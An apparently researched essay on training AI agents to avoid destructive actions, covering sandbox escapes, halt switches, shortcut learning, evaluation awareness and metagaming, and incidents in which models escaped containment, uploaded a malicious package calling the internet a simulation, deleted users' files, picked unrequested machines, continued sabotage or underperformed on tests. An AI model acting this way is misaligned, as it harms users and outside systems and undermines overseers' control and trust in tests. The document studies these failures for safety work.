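OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the whole cluster. It also paused some training for two weeks, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold afterward.

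These changes did not prevent another, smaller escape. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task with web search sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network filtering. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

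Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI ended internet access during frontier training in October. The company then had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. Finding these faults in a deliberate test is better than finding them in a training run, but they show how hard it is to seal a sandbox against a capable model.

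*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes how OpenAI currently contains its models during frontier training. Training runs without live internet access behind three barriers: the sandbox, a virtual machine, and a network boundary around the cluster. Monitors check all of the models' output, and a job stops automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI says it also wants a structured safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

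OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central halt switch that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of the decision to halt it. The switch acts on the servers that generate the output, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the switch breaks down, the output stops too.

DSec starts an average of about 35 new sandboxes a second, so about 310,000 would start in two and a half hours, but only about 1,200 in 35 seconds. At one damaging event per 100,000 rollouts, the faster halt reduces the expected number of further events from about three to 0.01. It can't prevent the initial damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and GitLab's engineer lost nearly 300 gigabytes in a second or two. The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or program decides to stop, and the failure in June was in that decision.

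### Realism against isolation

An agent on a closed network can't use some services that it would use on a real server. The possible replacements depend on the service.

| Service | Suitable replacement | What the agent may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Database, Git server, package index | The real software, inside the sandbox's own network | Packages that stop at a certain date |
| Documentation and public web pages | A recording | Links to pages that nobody saved |
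| Cloud provider, payments, email | A program that imitates the service and keeps track of its state | Missing operations and unnaturally fast replies |
| Live web search | A search over recorded pages | No recent results |

Recordings work when the agent only reads data but not when it changes something, because a recorded list of volumes would still include one the agent had deleted. As with emulators, the environment's code must track the state of anything the agent can destroy.

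Most hazards in files, Git and databases lose little realism when isolated, because everything that matters is already inside the sandbox. Cloud hazards lose more, because a developer can imitate the call that deletes a volume but not everything an engineer would find in the provider's support threads and status pages.

The agent may infer from the closed network that it is in training. It can try to reach a well-known website, compare the newest package's release date with the system clock, or notice that a supposedly busy shop receives no outside traffic. A refused connection is weak evidence by itself, because many production servers also block outbound traffic. Developers can make the restriction look ordinary with a working internal package index, a script that simulates the shop's customers, and a company policy that explains the blocked network.

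Developers should make the restriction clear enough that the agent doesn't waste its rollout looking for a way around it. The instructions can state that there is no internet access, and the grader can give credit to an agent that reports that a task cannot be done. Before training, developers should also run a known safe solution inside the sandbox, since a task that works on an office computer may depend on a download that the sandbox blocks. Where realism and isolation still conflict, isolation should come first, because an unrealistic environment may teach a less useful lesson, but an escape can harm people who never agreed to take part.

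The agent must eventually leave the closed network if anyone is to use it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release to the public. A developer could divide the path more finely, so that the agent gains access only as it passes each stage:

1. The agent trains on a mock service, where developers find faults in the task and the grader.
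2. It trains on real software with invented data in a closed network, where deletions have their real effects.
3. It reads a live system through an account that cannot change anything, and a program records the changes it proposes.
4. Staff use it for real work, with approval for dangerous actions.
5. Customers use it, with backups and narrow permissions in place.

The move to staff use is the largest step. At OpenAI, the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. The company calls this a major change in risk and then relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. Dry runs can catch common mistakes before staff use begins, but 3,000 dry runs with no destructive proposals would still be consistent with a rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a company whose staff start 10,000 sessions a week should expect about ten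 destructive proposals a week.

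## Does the agent learn caution, or only to recognise the test?

An agent that has stopped destroying data in training may have learned to check what a folder contains before deleting it, but other habits can earn the same reward. The agent may have linked danger to a surface cue, such as the word "production" in a folder's path, and still delete carelessly wherever the cue is missing. Or it may have recognised the setting as artificial, in which case it might spare data only because it expects a grader to look, or treat losses as unreal. Developers can remove most of the reward for relying on a cue. They have much less control over whether the agent recognises the setting, because it really is in training.

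### When one word predicts the danger

Relying on a cue is a form of shortcut learning. A model learns to rely on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but isn't the reason that answer is right. It then makes mistakes where the feature no longer predicts the answer.

Suppose a developer builds 2,000 versions of the disk task. In half of them, the folder holds the only copy of something valuable, and in the other half it holds junk. Valuable data is usually on production systems, so the developer puts the word "production" in the paths of 950 valuable folders and 50 junk ones. Now suppose an agent spares every folder with that word in its path and deletes the rest, without ever opening a folder.

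| | Deletion is harmful | Deletion is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Path contains "production" | 950 tasks: spares the folder, correctly | 50 tasks: spares the folder, needlessly |
| Path does not contain it | 50 tasks: deletes the folder and loses the data | 950 tasks: deletes the folder, correctly |

This agent is right in 1,900 of 2,000 tasks (95%). On a server whose owner never uses the word, it deletes every folder it considers, including the valuable ones.

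Training gives the agent little reason to stop relying on the word. Suppose a correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and inspecting the folder deducts 0.02. An agent that always inspects averages 0.98, only 0.03 more than one that reads the word. In 95% of tasks, rollouts that rely on the word score slightly higher, so the versions of GRPO that divide by the spread of rewards favour the shortcut, just as they favoured blind deletion when valuable data was rare.

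Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, produced such a shortcut on purpose. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and maths problems, which usually call for Python. In each run they attached an irrelevant marker to one kind of question. In one run, they gave the factual questions a label that looked like a web-index reference. The trained agent then searched the web on 40.1% of school maths problems with the label and 0.9% of those without it. Its accuracy was almost the same with the label (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so checking only the answers would hardly have revealed the shortcut.

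A strong shortcut seems to need both a skill that the agent has mastered and a cue whose meaning fits that skill. The agent became good at searching during training but made little progress with Python, and markers that suggested code had little effect on its use of Python. Attaching these markers to the factual questions instead increased needless searching by at most 3.5 percentage points. Caution training could easily provide both the skill and the cue, since developers want a competent agent and "production" already suggests danger.

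The effect also depended on how strongly the marker was correlated with factual questions. With a different marker, needless searches on harder maths problems rose by 12 to 22 points when at least 80% of the marked training questions were factual, and by about 2 points at most when the share was 70% or lower. In the disk example, the share is above 80%, since 95% of the folders marked "production" are valuable. These results don't establish 70% as a safe limit, because Yang and colleagues trained one small model, once per condition, for only 30 steps.

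Models with ordinary safety training also rely on tool names. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a safe tool that kept returning errors and a harmful one that would finish the task, then applied pressure such as deadlines. When they renamed a harmful tool from `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` to something like `enable_direct_log_access_mode`, the misuse score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. They left the tool's function and the explicit warnings about its consequences unchanged. o4-mini was among the models most sensitive to names, and it is now old. The experiment also doesn't show which part of its training made it rely on them.

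*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers a possible explanation: in safety training, reasoning models quickly learn to rely on formatting and on trigger words such as "exploit", which also appear in harmless requests. Their training scores level off before they have learned to recognise harmful intent. The same could happen in the disk task. Once most rollouts follow the word and score 1, few groups contain the differences in score that GRPO needs to teach the agent anything better.

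### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two environments that differ in only one feature. To break the link between the word "production" and harm, that feature should be whether the deletion is harmful. Suppose both environments contain a folder called `/production/old_export`, with the same size and dates. In one, the folder is the only copy of last year's orders. In the other, the current database also holds those orders, and the agent can confirm this by comparing the folder with the database. A second pair uses the path `/temp/old_export`.

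The word-reading agent keeps both folders in the first pair and deletes both in the second, so it is right half the time. Its average falls from 0.95 to 0.5, while the agent that inspects still earns 0.98.

This removes the shortcut's advantage but may not teach the agent to inspect. If the trainer divides by the spread, the 0.02 that the word-reading agent saves in half of the paired tasks roughly cancels the 0.98 it loses in the other half. The developer should therefore drop the division as well, or stop penalising reasonable inspections.

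Pairs also protect only against cues the developer has thought of. If the spare copy is always on a disk called `backup`, the agent can learn to look for that name. A better design varies the evidence, so that a deletion is safe in one task because a verified copy exists, and in another because a script can regenerate the files.

On real servers, though, the word "production" is useful information, and an agent shouldn't learn to ignore it. Ideally, the agent would look more closely when it sees the word, but wouldn't base its decision on the word alone. For that reason, the training set should probably include some ordinary, unpaired tasks.

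Yang and colleagues instead used a judging model to decide whether each tool call was necessary, and penalised each unnecessary one by 0.5. The effect of the markers fell to 0.3 points or less, with little or no loss of accuracy. A caution environment could similarly penalise a deletion made without evidence, even when the folder turns out to be junk. The agent would then not earn full marks for a lucky guess, although it might learn to persuade the judge.

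### Testing what the agent learned

To find out whether an agent has learned caution or only to recognise the test, a developer can change the environment after training and check whether the agent's decisions follow cues from training or the actual hazards.

| Test | Example | Agent that relies on the cue | Agent that checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the cue | The junk is in `/production`, the orders in `/temp` | Spares the junk and deletes the orders | Deletes the junk and spares the orders |
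| Remove the warning | A note saying "live data" disappears, but the data stay live | Deletes the data | Finds today's rows and spares them |
| Make a familiar command harmless | `rm -rf` on a folder with a verified copy | Refuses, or asks needlessly | Verifies the copy and deletes the folder |
| Hold out a family of hazards | Training covers files and Git, and the test uses cloud volumes | Behaves much as it did before training | Looks for backups and for anything that uses the volume |

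*PropensityBench* in effect performs a cue swap by renaming tools. The harmless-command test matters because an agent that refuses everything can look careful on the other tests.

Experiments by Anthropic suggest how much a warning can matter. In September 2026 the company published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Researchers restarted the model partway through the recorded session and added different pieces of text.

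| Text added | Reruns in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company's web domain was years old | About 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed it was real and assumed it was part of the exercise. An explicit prohibition did make a difference, but the effect of prohibitions fades. In another incident, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Claude Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, and in 40% when three more turns followed. A developer who always places a warning just before the dangerous step would miss this weakness, and few real servers give a warning at that point.

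Holding out a whole family of hazards is the most demanding of the four tests. OpenAI built some of its tests after it finished training GPT-6 Astra. In one, an agent doing office work runs into a refusal such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of rollouts, and Astra did so in 19%. This is some evidence that training carried over to new situations. But a new test may not contain a new kind of hazard, so a developer should decide which families to hold out before training starts.

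An agent can also fail these tests because the environment is confusing. Gerson and Aditya, who built more than 20 environments for studying why models misbehave, recommend situations in which:

- the behaviour has several plausible causes;
- training does not already make it predictable;
- the instructions have one clear meaning;
- nothing nudges the model towards the behaviour;
- the events could happen in reality.

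Surprising behaviour is mostly useful for practising how to investigate models, which is the source's purpose. Its advice about clear instructions, nudges and realism also applies to tests of caution.

Their example of an unclear instruction comes from an arithmetic test. The model read in a document that developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looked like an attempt to protect itself, but its reasoning suggested it thought the user wanted a low score. After Gerson and Aditya clarified the user's intention in two ways, the rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to 0% in the same kind of test. An agent told to "clear out everything old" may similarly delete an archive because it misunderstood the request. If a clearer request prevents this, the wording was at fault.

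They also describe a guessing game in which the program's code reveals where the answer is stored. Some models read the answer, but they may have interpreted the leak as part of the puzzle. An agent in a caution environment could likewise interpret a password that grants full access as part of the task if it is left in an obvious place.

### When the agent reasons about its grader

Matched pairs can't distinguish an agent that is always careful from one that is careful only when it suspects a test. To tell them apart, the developer would need some rollouts in which the agent could destroy a real company's data. Without such rollouts, both agents earn the same reward, so GRPO neither favours the agent that is careful only in tests nor corrects it.

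OpenAI tracks this problem by having another model read the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and not only about the task. The term is broader than evaluation awareness, the belief that one is in a test or in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports metagaming during training as well as in tests. The rate varied widely between sets of training tasks and rose slightly overall as training went on. OpenAI found a similar rise for GPT-6 Astra.

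The rise during training matters because GRPO reinforces everything the agent wrote in a successful rollout, including its reasoning. If an agent spares a table after writing that the grader will probably compare tables, training makes both the careful action and that reasoning more likely. The cards do not show that this caused the rise.

In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed especially often on impossible coding tasks. Astra did so in a hacking exercise where OpenAI had planted a forbidden shortcut, mostly reasoning about whether the task was impossible on purpose. In deployment simulation, where a model continues recorded real sessions, metagaming was very rare for GPT-5.6 Sol and somewhat more common for Astra. So tasks without a fair solution seem to prompt models to reason about the grader, which is another reason to include a safe route.

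The GPT-6 Astra card also gives figures for evaluation awareness that models stated in their reasoning. Some of these figures come from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception.

| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of staff coding sessions | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| Apollo's tests, second-highest reasoning effort | 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
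| Apollo's tests, highest reasoning effort | 50.6% | None given |

The recorded sessions behind OpenAI's simulation had a rate of 0.76%, but they came from a mixture of models, so the difference may not be due to the simulation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because awareness was so high and testing time so short.

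These figures may miss much of the awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured the internal activity of six open models along a single direction that separates test-like wording from ordinary wording. Given one benchmark question and one real user's message, this measurement identified which was which more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer. Yet a judging model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the written responses, and the measurement hardly predicted which responses would contain one. Benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in topic and style, so the measurement may partly reflect those differences.

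*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking an agent afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while it was working. The paper describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it believes it is being evaluated, so the hints reveal the belief even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. This works only for models trained in this way. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than that of earlier models and that Astra can control it better. A low rate of mentioning tests in that reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't recognise them than it was for earlier models.

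### "It's a sandbox anyway"

The worst incident Anthropic studied involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model's reasoning described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic doubts that the model weighed the evidence fairly. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each command's output on its own, judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Researchers then reran the moment when it settled on the upload. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. But the model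 still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before, so its belief in a simulation seems to have been more an excuse for the upload than the reason for it. It abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to see how newer models would behave when the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. In 150 runs per model, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated.

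This could mean that the models would hold back if they thought anyone might get hurt. Anthropic is cautious about drawing that conclusion, because the models were right that the environment was a simulation. An automated auditor played the other people and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and its messages may have sounded like a language model's. The models may have reasonably inferred from these messages that the environment was simulated, or they may have been making an excuse when faced with an impossible task. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the models' statement was true in every run, whereas in the original incident a model made the same statement and was wrong.

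Anthropic found the same excuse in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, where the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the website or application was fake. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway". Most cases came from a small group of tasks in which a fault had blocked the intended solution. The rate in such tasks fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training, so training does not seem to have rewarded the excuse consistently. But most training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

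In one remedy that looks promising, Anthropic adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. To test environments of this general kind, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training, trained a version with more of them, and compared it with the final Mythos 5. On a separate test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, the version with more of these environments averaged about 2.8, the final model about 4.1, and their shared checkpoint about 5.2. The test was also simulated, so it measures only whether a model makes fewer excuses in simulations.

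### What awareness does to the measured rate

Suppose an agent destroys data in 3% of test rollouts and suspects a test in half of them. If *a* is the share of rollouts with suspicion, the measured rate is

$$r = a\,r_{\text{suspicious}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unsuspecting}}$$

The same 3% can describe very different agents.

| Effect of awareness | Rate when suspicious | Rate when unsuspecting |
|---|---|---|
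| It hides bad behaviour completely | 0% | 6% |
| It excuses behaviour the agent would otherwise avoid | 6% | 0% |
| It changes nothing | 3% | 3% |

If agents always wrote down their suspicions, a developer could compare the rollouts in which the agent suspected a test with those in which it didn't. OpenAI did something similar with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in its simulation of staff coding sessions. On the tasks where neither model had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, so stated awareness doesn't explain its lead. Unstated awareness might still explain some of it. Suspicion is also unlikely to be spread evenly across rollouts, because a tempting hazard tends to make an agent suspicious. The rollouts without suspicion may therefore be mostly the ones with little to destroy.

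There is evidence for each row of the table. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test refused more often and got inflated safety scores. These results support the view that awareness of being tested hides bad behaviour, but blatantly harmful requests may lead models both to suspect a test and to refuse.

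Changing a model's awareness of being tested is a better way to check whether its caution depends on that awareness. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) identified internal activity associated with test awareness and increased or decreased it. This changed how safely the models behaved, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. A model that recognises a test can aim for a good result, or it can comply with a harmful request because the consequences seem unreal.

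Other work finds that awareness of being tested has little effect. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added statements about being tested to the written reasoning of open models, or removed them, and the models' behaviour changed only slightly. However, such edits may leave an unstated belief in place. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat and found that calling it a simulation did not by itself make them act more safely. The agents' reports stopped mentioning a simulation once the researchers corrected unrealistic details.

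These results are compatible if the effect of recognising a test depends on what the agent thinks the test is for. An agent might act more aggressively if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise, and more carefully if it sees a folder marked "do not delete" and thinks its conduct is being tested. An agent in a caution environment could reason either way, so a developer can't assume that test awareness makes the agent look more cautious than it is.

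Carelessness that an agent excuses by saying "it's only a sandbox" is the easier problem to train against. A developer can build some environments that look obviously fake and others that look real, and penalise lost data equally in both, so the agent loses reward even when it thinks the data is fake. This doesn't correct an agent that behaves well only when it suspects it is being graded, since that agent would be careful in both kinds of environment. To catch it, the developer needs situations that don't make it suspicious, and recorded real work is the most promising source of them.

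## How realistic must a hazard be for caution to transfer?

Recorded work is scarce, often private and hard to restart, so most training for caution will have to use less realistic environments. How much this matters depends on which kind of realism is missing. There are at least four kinds, and a developer can provide each without the others.

| Kind of realism | In the disk task | Likely effect of leaving it out |
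|---|---|---|
| Working software | `rm` removes the folder, and the folder stays removed | The agent learns effects that real commands don't have |
| Lifelike data | `old_export` holds plausible orders, with sizes and dates that fit | Inspecting the folder reveals nothing, so the agent stops inspecting |
| Believable task and history | The request comes after two hours of ordinary work, some of it unsuccessful | The agent is careful only at the start of a fresh task |
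| Apparent stakes | Nothing suggests that the loss is harmless | The agent is careful only for a grader, or careless because nobody can get hurt |

A container with an empty database has working software but no realistic data. A real PostgreSQL server filled with a generated company's data has both, but a frantic request to free space can still make the task look staged. OpenAI's tool simulator continues a real history, but a language model writes some of the results.

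Some kinds of realism are also harder to create than others. Real server software is easy to install, and a generator can fill it with data in minutes. A realistic history takes longer, because a person or another agent has to do the hours of work that come before the dangerous moment. No developer can guarantee that the stakes will look real to the agent.

### Detail or variety

The argument for realistic detail is that accidents often depend on small technical facts. The 48,000 files disappeared because a script followed Windows junctions, and PocketOS lost its backups because Railway kept them on the deleted volume. A developer who leaves out such facts removes the hazard, so the agent never practises noticing it. If this argument is right, agents should be less cautious in real systems that differ more from the training environment, and they should learn more from a few accurate copies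 of real systems than from thousands of simplified ones.

The argument for variety comes from robotics. A robot trained in a single simulator often fails on a real table because the simulated lighting, weights and friction are all slightly wrong. Researchers therefore use domain randomisation, changing these properties at random between episodes, often to values that no real room would have. A policy that works in all of these inaccurate worlds can't depend on the peculiarities of one, so it can handle the real table as another variation. The equivalent for servers would be thousands of crude worlds with different businesses, software and kinds of loss, in which the only constant is that checking before deleting gives better results. Caution should then transfer to kinds of hazard that the agent never practised, and it should grow more with the number of kinds in training than with how realistic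 each one is. Chen and colleagues' results with emulated worlds support this view for competence, but they did not measure caution.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose real accidents fall into *K* equally common families, and each training environment covers one family at random. Let *t* be the chance that an agent trained on a family avoids that kind of accident on a real server. Training in *n* environments then prevents a share of accidents equal to

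$$s=t\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{n}\right]$$

Say a developer can afford either 50 detailed environments, with *t* = 90%, or 1,000 crude ones, with *t* = 30%.

| Number of accident families | Prevented by 50 detailed environments | Prevented by 1,000 crude environments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 30% |
| 200 | 20% | 30% |

Detailed hazards are the better choice if accidents repeat a few patterns, and varied hazards are better if nearly every accident is different. The figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the main hope for variety, that practice with many families of hazards produces a habit that also works in unpracticed ones.

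The comparison with robotics has two weaknesses. First, robotics researchers know that friction matters, so they vary it, but a developer who has never thought about junctions won't vary how links behave. Second, if all the worlds are crude, crudeness becomes a reliable cue. An agent could learn to be careful in sparse, tidy worlds with an obvious trap, but not on a large, messy server. Some of the worlds therefore have to be detailed.

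### Two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners, describes two tests of destructive behaviour, one much more realistic than the other.

In the first, the model is partway through a task on a production system. It is short of time, can't reach a person, and the task is hard to finish without side effects. Another language model writes the tool results. The model fails if it takes a destructive action, or if it is ineffective, meaning it refuses or gives up before looking properly for a safe alternative. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and ineffective in another 0.5%. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page of notes on the card, its total failure rate was 0.8%, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

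For the second test, Anthropic searched its staff's Claude Code sessions for cases where a model had forced a Git operation, deleted files or killed jobs without explicit permission. It cut each session just before the destructive action, had a model choose the next action, and used a judging model to decide whether that action was destructive. According to the notes, Anthropic's chart shows rates of destructive actions of 18 to 25% for Mythos Preview and 40 to 48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also says in its own description that Mythos Preview did better and that all the rates were below 50%.

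It is tempting to conclude that a model with a 0.3% rate in simulation is at least 60 times as destructive in real work. But the second test includes only moments at which a model had already done something destructive, and this selection alone could produce such a gap. If *p* is the probability of a destructive action at a given moment, a session enters the test in proportion to *p*, and the model then repeats the mistake with probability *p*. The expected result is

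$$\text{resampled rate}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

where E is the average over all moments. Suppose a model faces 10,000 decisions, of which 9,900 carry no risk and 100 carry a 25% risk. It acts destructively in 0.25% of all decisions, but in 25% of those that the test selects. These numbers are close to the published ones, with no difference in realism at all. (The formula is exact only when a model continues its own sessions, and Anthropic also had each model continue the other's.)

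The tests differ in several other ways too.

| | Simulated production system | Resumed coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | A language model invents them | Real up to the cut, and none afterwards |
| History | Invented | Real |
| What the model does | Works on the rest of the task | Chooses one action |
| Moments tested | Scenarios written to be tempting | Moments just before a known destructive action |
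| What counts as failure | Disrupting other users or services, or giving up too early | An action that the judging model calls destructive |

The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the gap between the tests. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, failures fell by about 90% in the simulated system but by only about half in the resumed sessions. A developer who ran only the simulated test might have overestimated the progress in situations where real sessions go wrong. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the simulated test also counts ineffectiveness as failure, and Anthropic warns that the size of the difference between models in the resumed sessions depends heavily on whose sessions they continue.

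Outside testers found something similar with early versions of Mythos Preview. The model never tried to compromise AI safety research when given fresh research tasks. When it had to continue a session that already contained small acts of sabotage, one version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The possibility of being in a test appeared in the model's reasoning in 12% of the fresh tasks but only 2.2% of the continued sessions. A history seems to make a situation more convincing and to lead the model to continue behaviour it would not start by itself. An agent that has already skipped two checks may be more likely to skip a third, and an environment that always begins with no earlier violations gives it no practice in stopping after it has started to skip them.

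An environment can be unconvincing even when its task is real. The testers used their evaluation software to reproduce tasks from real use, then asked Mythos Preview to pick out the genuine records. It was right 78% of the time, presumably because the software left traces.

Later Claude models have not improved steadily on this. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour, and found that it still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goal. When monitoring Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found some unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, all aimed at finishing the user's task. An outside partner also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. The monitoring figure isn't comparable with the earlier tests, because most monitored work doesn't tempt the model to act destructively.

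Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that it recognises such actions as transgressions while carrying them out. More realistic data would do little for such a model, because it already recognises the problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes experiments in which Anthropic strengthened particular patterns of Mythos Preview's internal activity. Patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while patterns associated with caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. At least part of what has to transfer may therefore be a habit of stopping to think, which doesn't depend on any particular software.

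### GPT-5.6 and the home folder

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to leave users' edits alone, and the model's card of 9 July 2026 describes the flagship version, Sol, as still strong at avoiding overwrites. Within a week, developers were reporting lost data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three cases. In one, the damage allegedly began after the model had finished the task. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, also reports that some developers lost entire databases.

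Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said on 16 July that OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports of deletions. In the statement that Willison quoted, he traced most of them to a mistake with `$HOME`, in sessions with full access, no sandbox and no automatic review of commands. The `HOME` variable stores the location of the user's personal folder, where many programs keep their settings. To protect those settings during a test, an agent may point `HOME` at a temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. GPT-5.6 tried to do this but deleted the real home folder instead.

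The statement doesn't give the exact commands, but two ordinary mistakes would have this effect. An agent might type

`HOME=/tmp/scratch rm -rf "$HOME"`

in the belief that this deletes `/tmp/scratch`. But the shell replaces `$HOME` with its old value before the new one takes effect, so the command deletes the user's files. Or the agent might set the variable in one command and delete the folder in the next, without realising that its tool starts a new shell each time and forgets the change.

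GPT-5.6's training on user edits could hardly have prevented this. The agent apparently believed it was deleting its own temporary folder, so even an agent careful with other people's data might have run the command. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the trained behaviour transfers.

Both sides of the argument about realism can explain the accident. An advocate of variety would say that training lacked a type of hazard in which the agent is wrong about what it is deleting. An advocate of detail would point out that the home folder in a typical training container is nearly empty, so an agent that deleted it would lose nothing that the grader checks. Training might even reinforce the command as a tidy way to finish. An emulator could be worse, because it might repeat the agent's mistake and report that the temporary folder was gone. To reproduce this hazard, a developer needs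 a real shell, a home folder with files worth keeping, and a grader that checks files outside the project.

An earlier case inside OpenAI had a different cause. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. The model later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

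Here the model had recognised that the names didn't match, and no detail of the software misled it, so it only had to ask. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to both overeagerness and the assumption that anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden is allowed. It also suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort contributed, and found the effects stronger when the instructions emphasised persistence.

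More realistic testing gave a clearer warning than the dedicated overwriting test, on which Sol looked only slightly worse than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding sessions, Sol took more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed a similar increase. OpenAI published both results in the release card, so the replay had shown the general trend before the July reports, though not the particular mistake.

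The planned response was mostly changes outside the model. Sottiaux promised new standing instructions, more guidance towards safer permission settings, and extra safeguards in the surrounding software, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Among these sources, only a short summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, describes the eventual fix. It lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stricter automatic checks on dangerous deletions, and additional reinforcement learning on safety.

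OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card dated 6 August, introduced updated models in ChatGPT but noted that Codex was still using the July versions. Any improvement in Codex before that date must therefore have come from the instructions, the checks or users' own precautions rather than the additional training. A mistaken `$HOME` also doesn't explain every complaint. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions the deletion of whole production databases, which the mistake would explain only if the databases were stored in the home folder.

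### GPT-6 Astra's improvement

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol in several settings.

| Setting and measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace tests: destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
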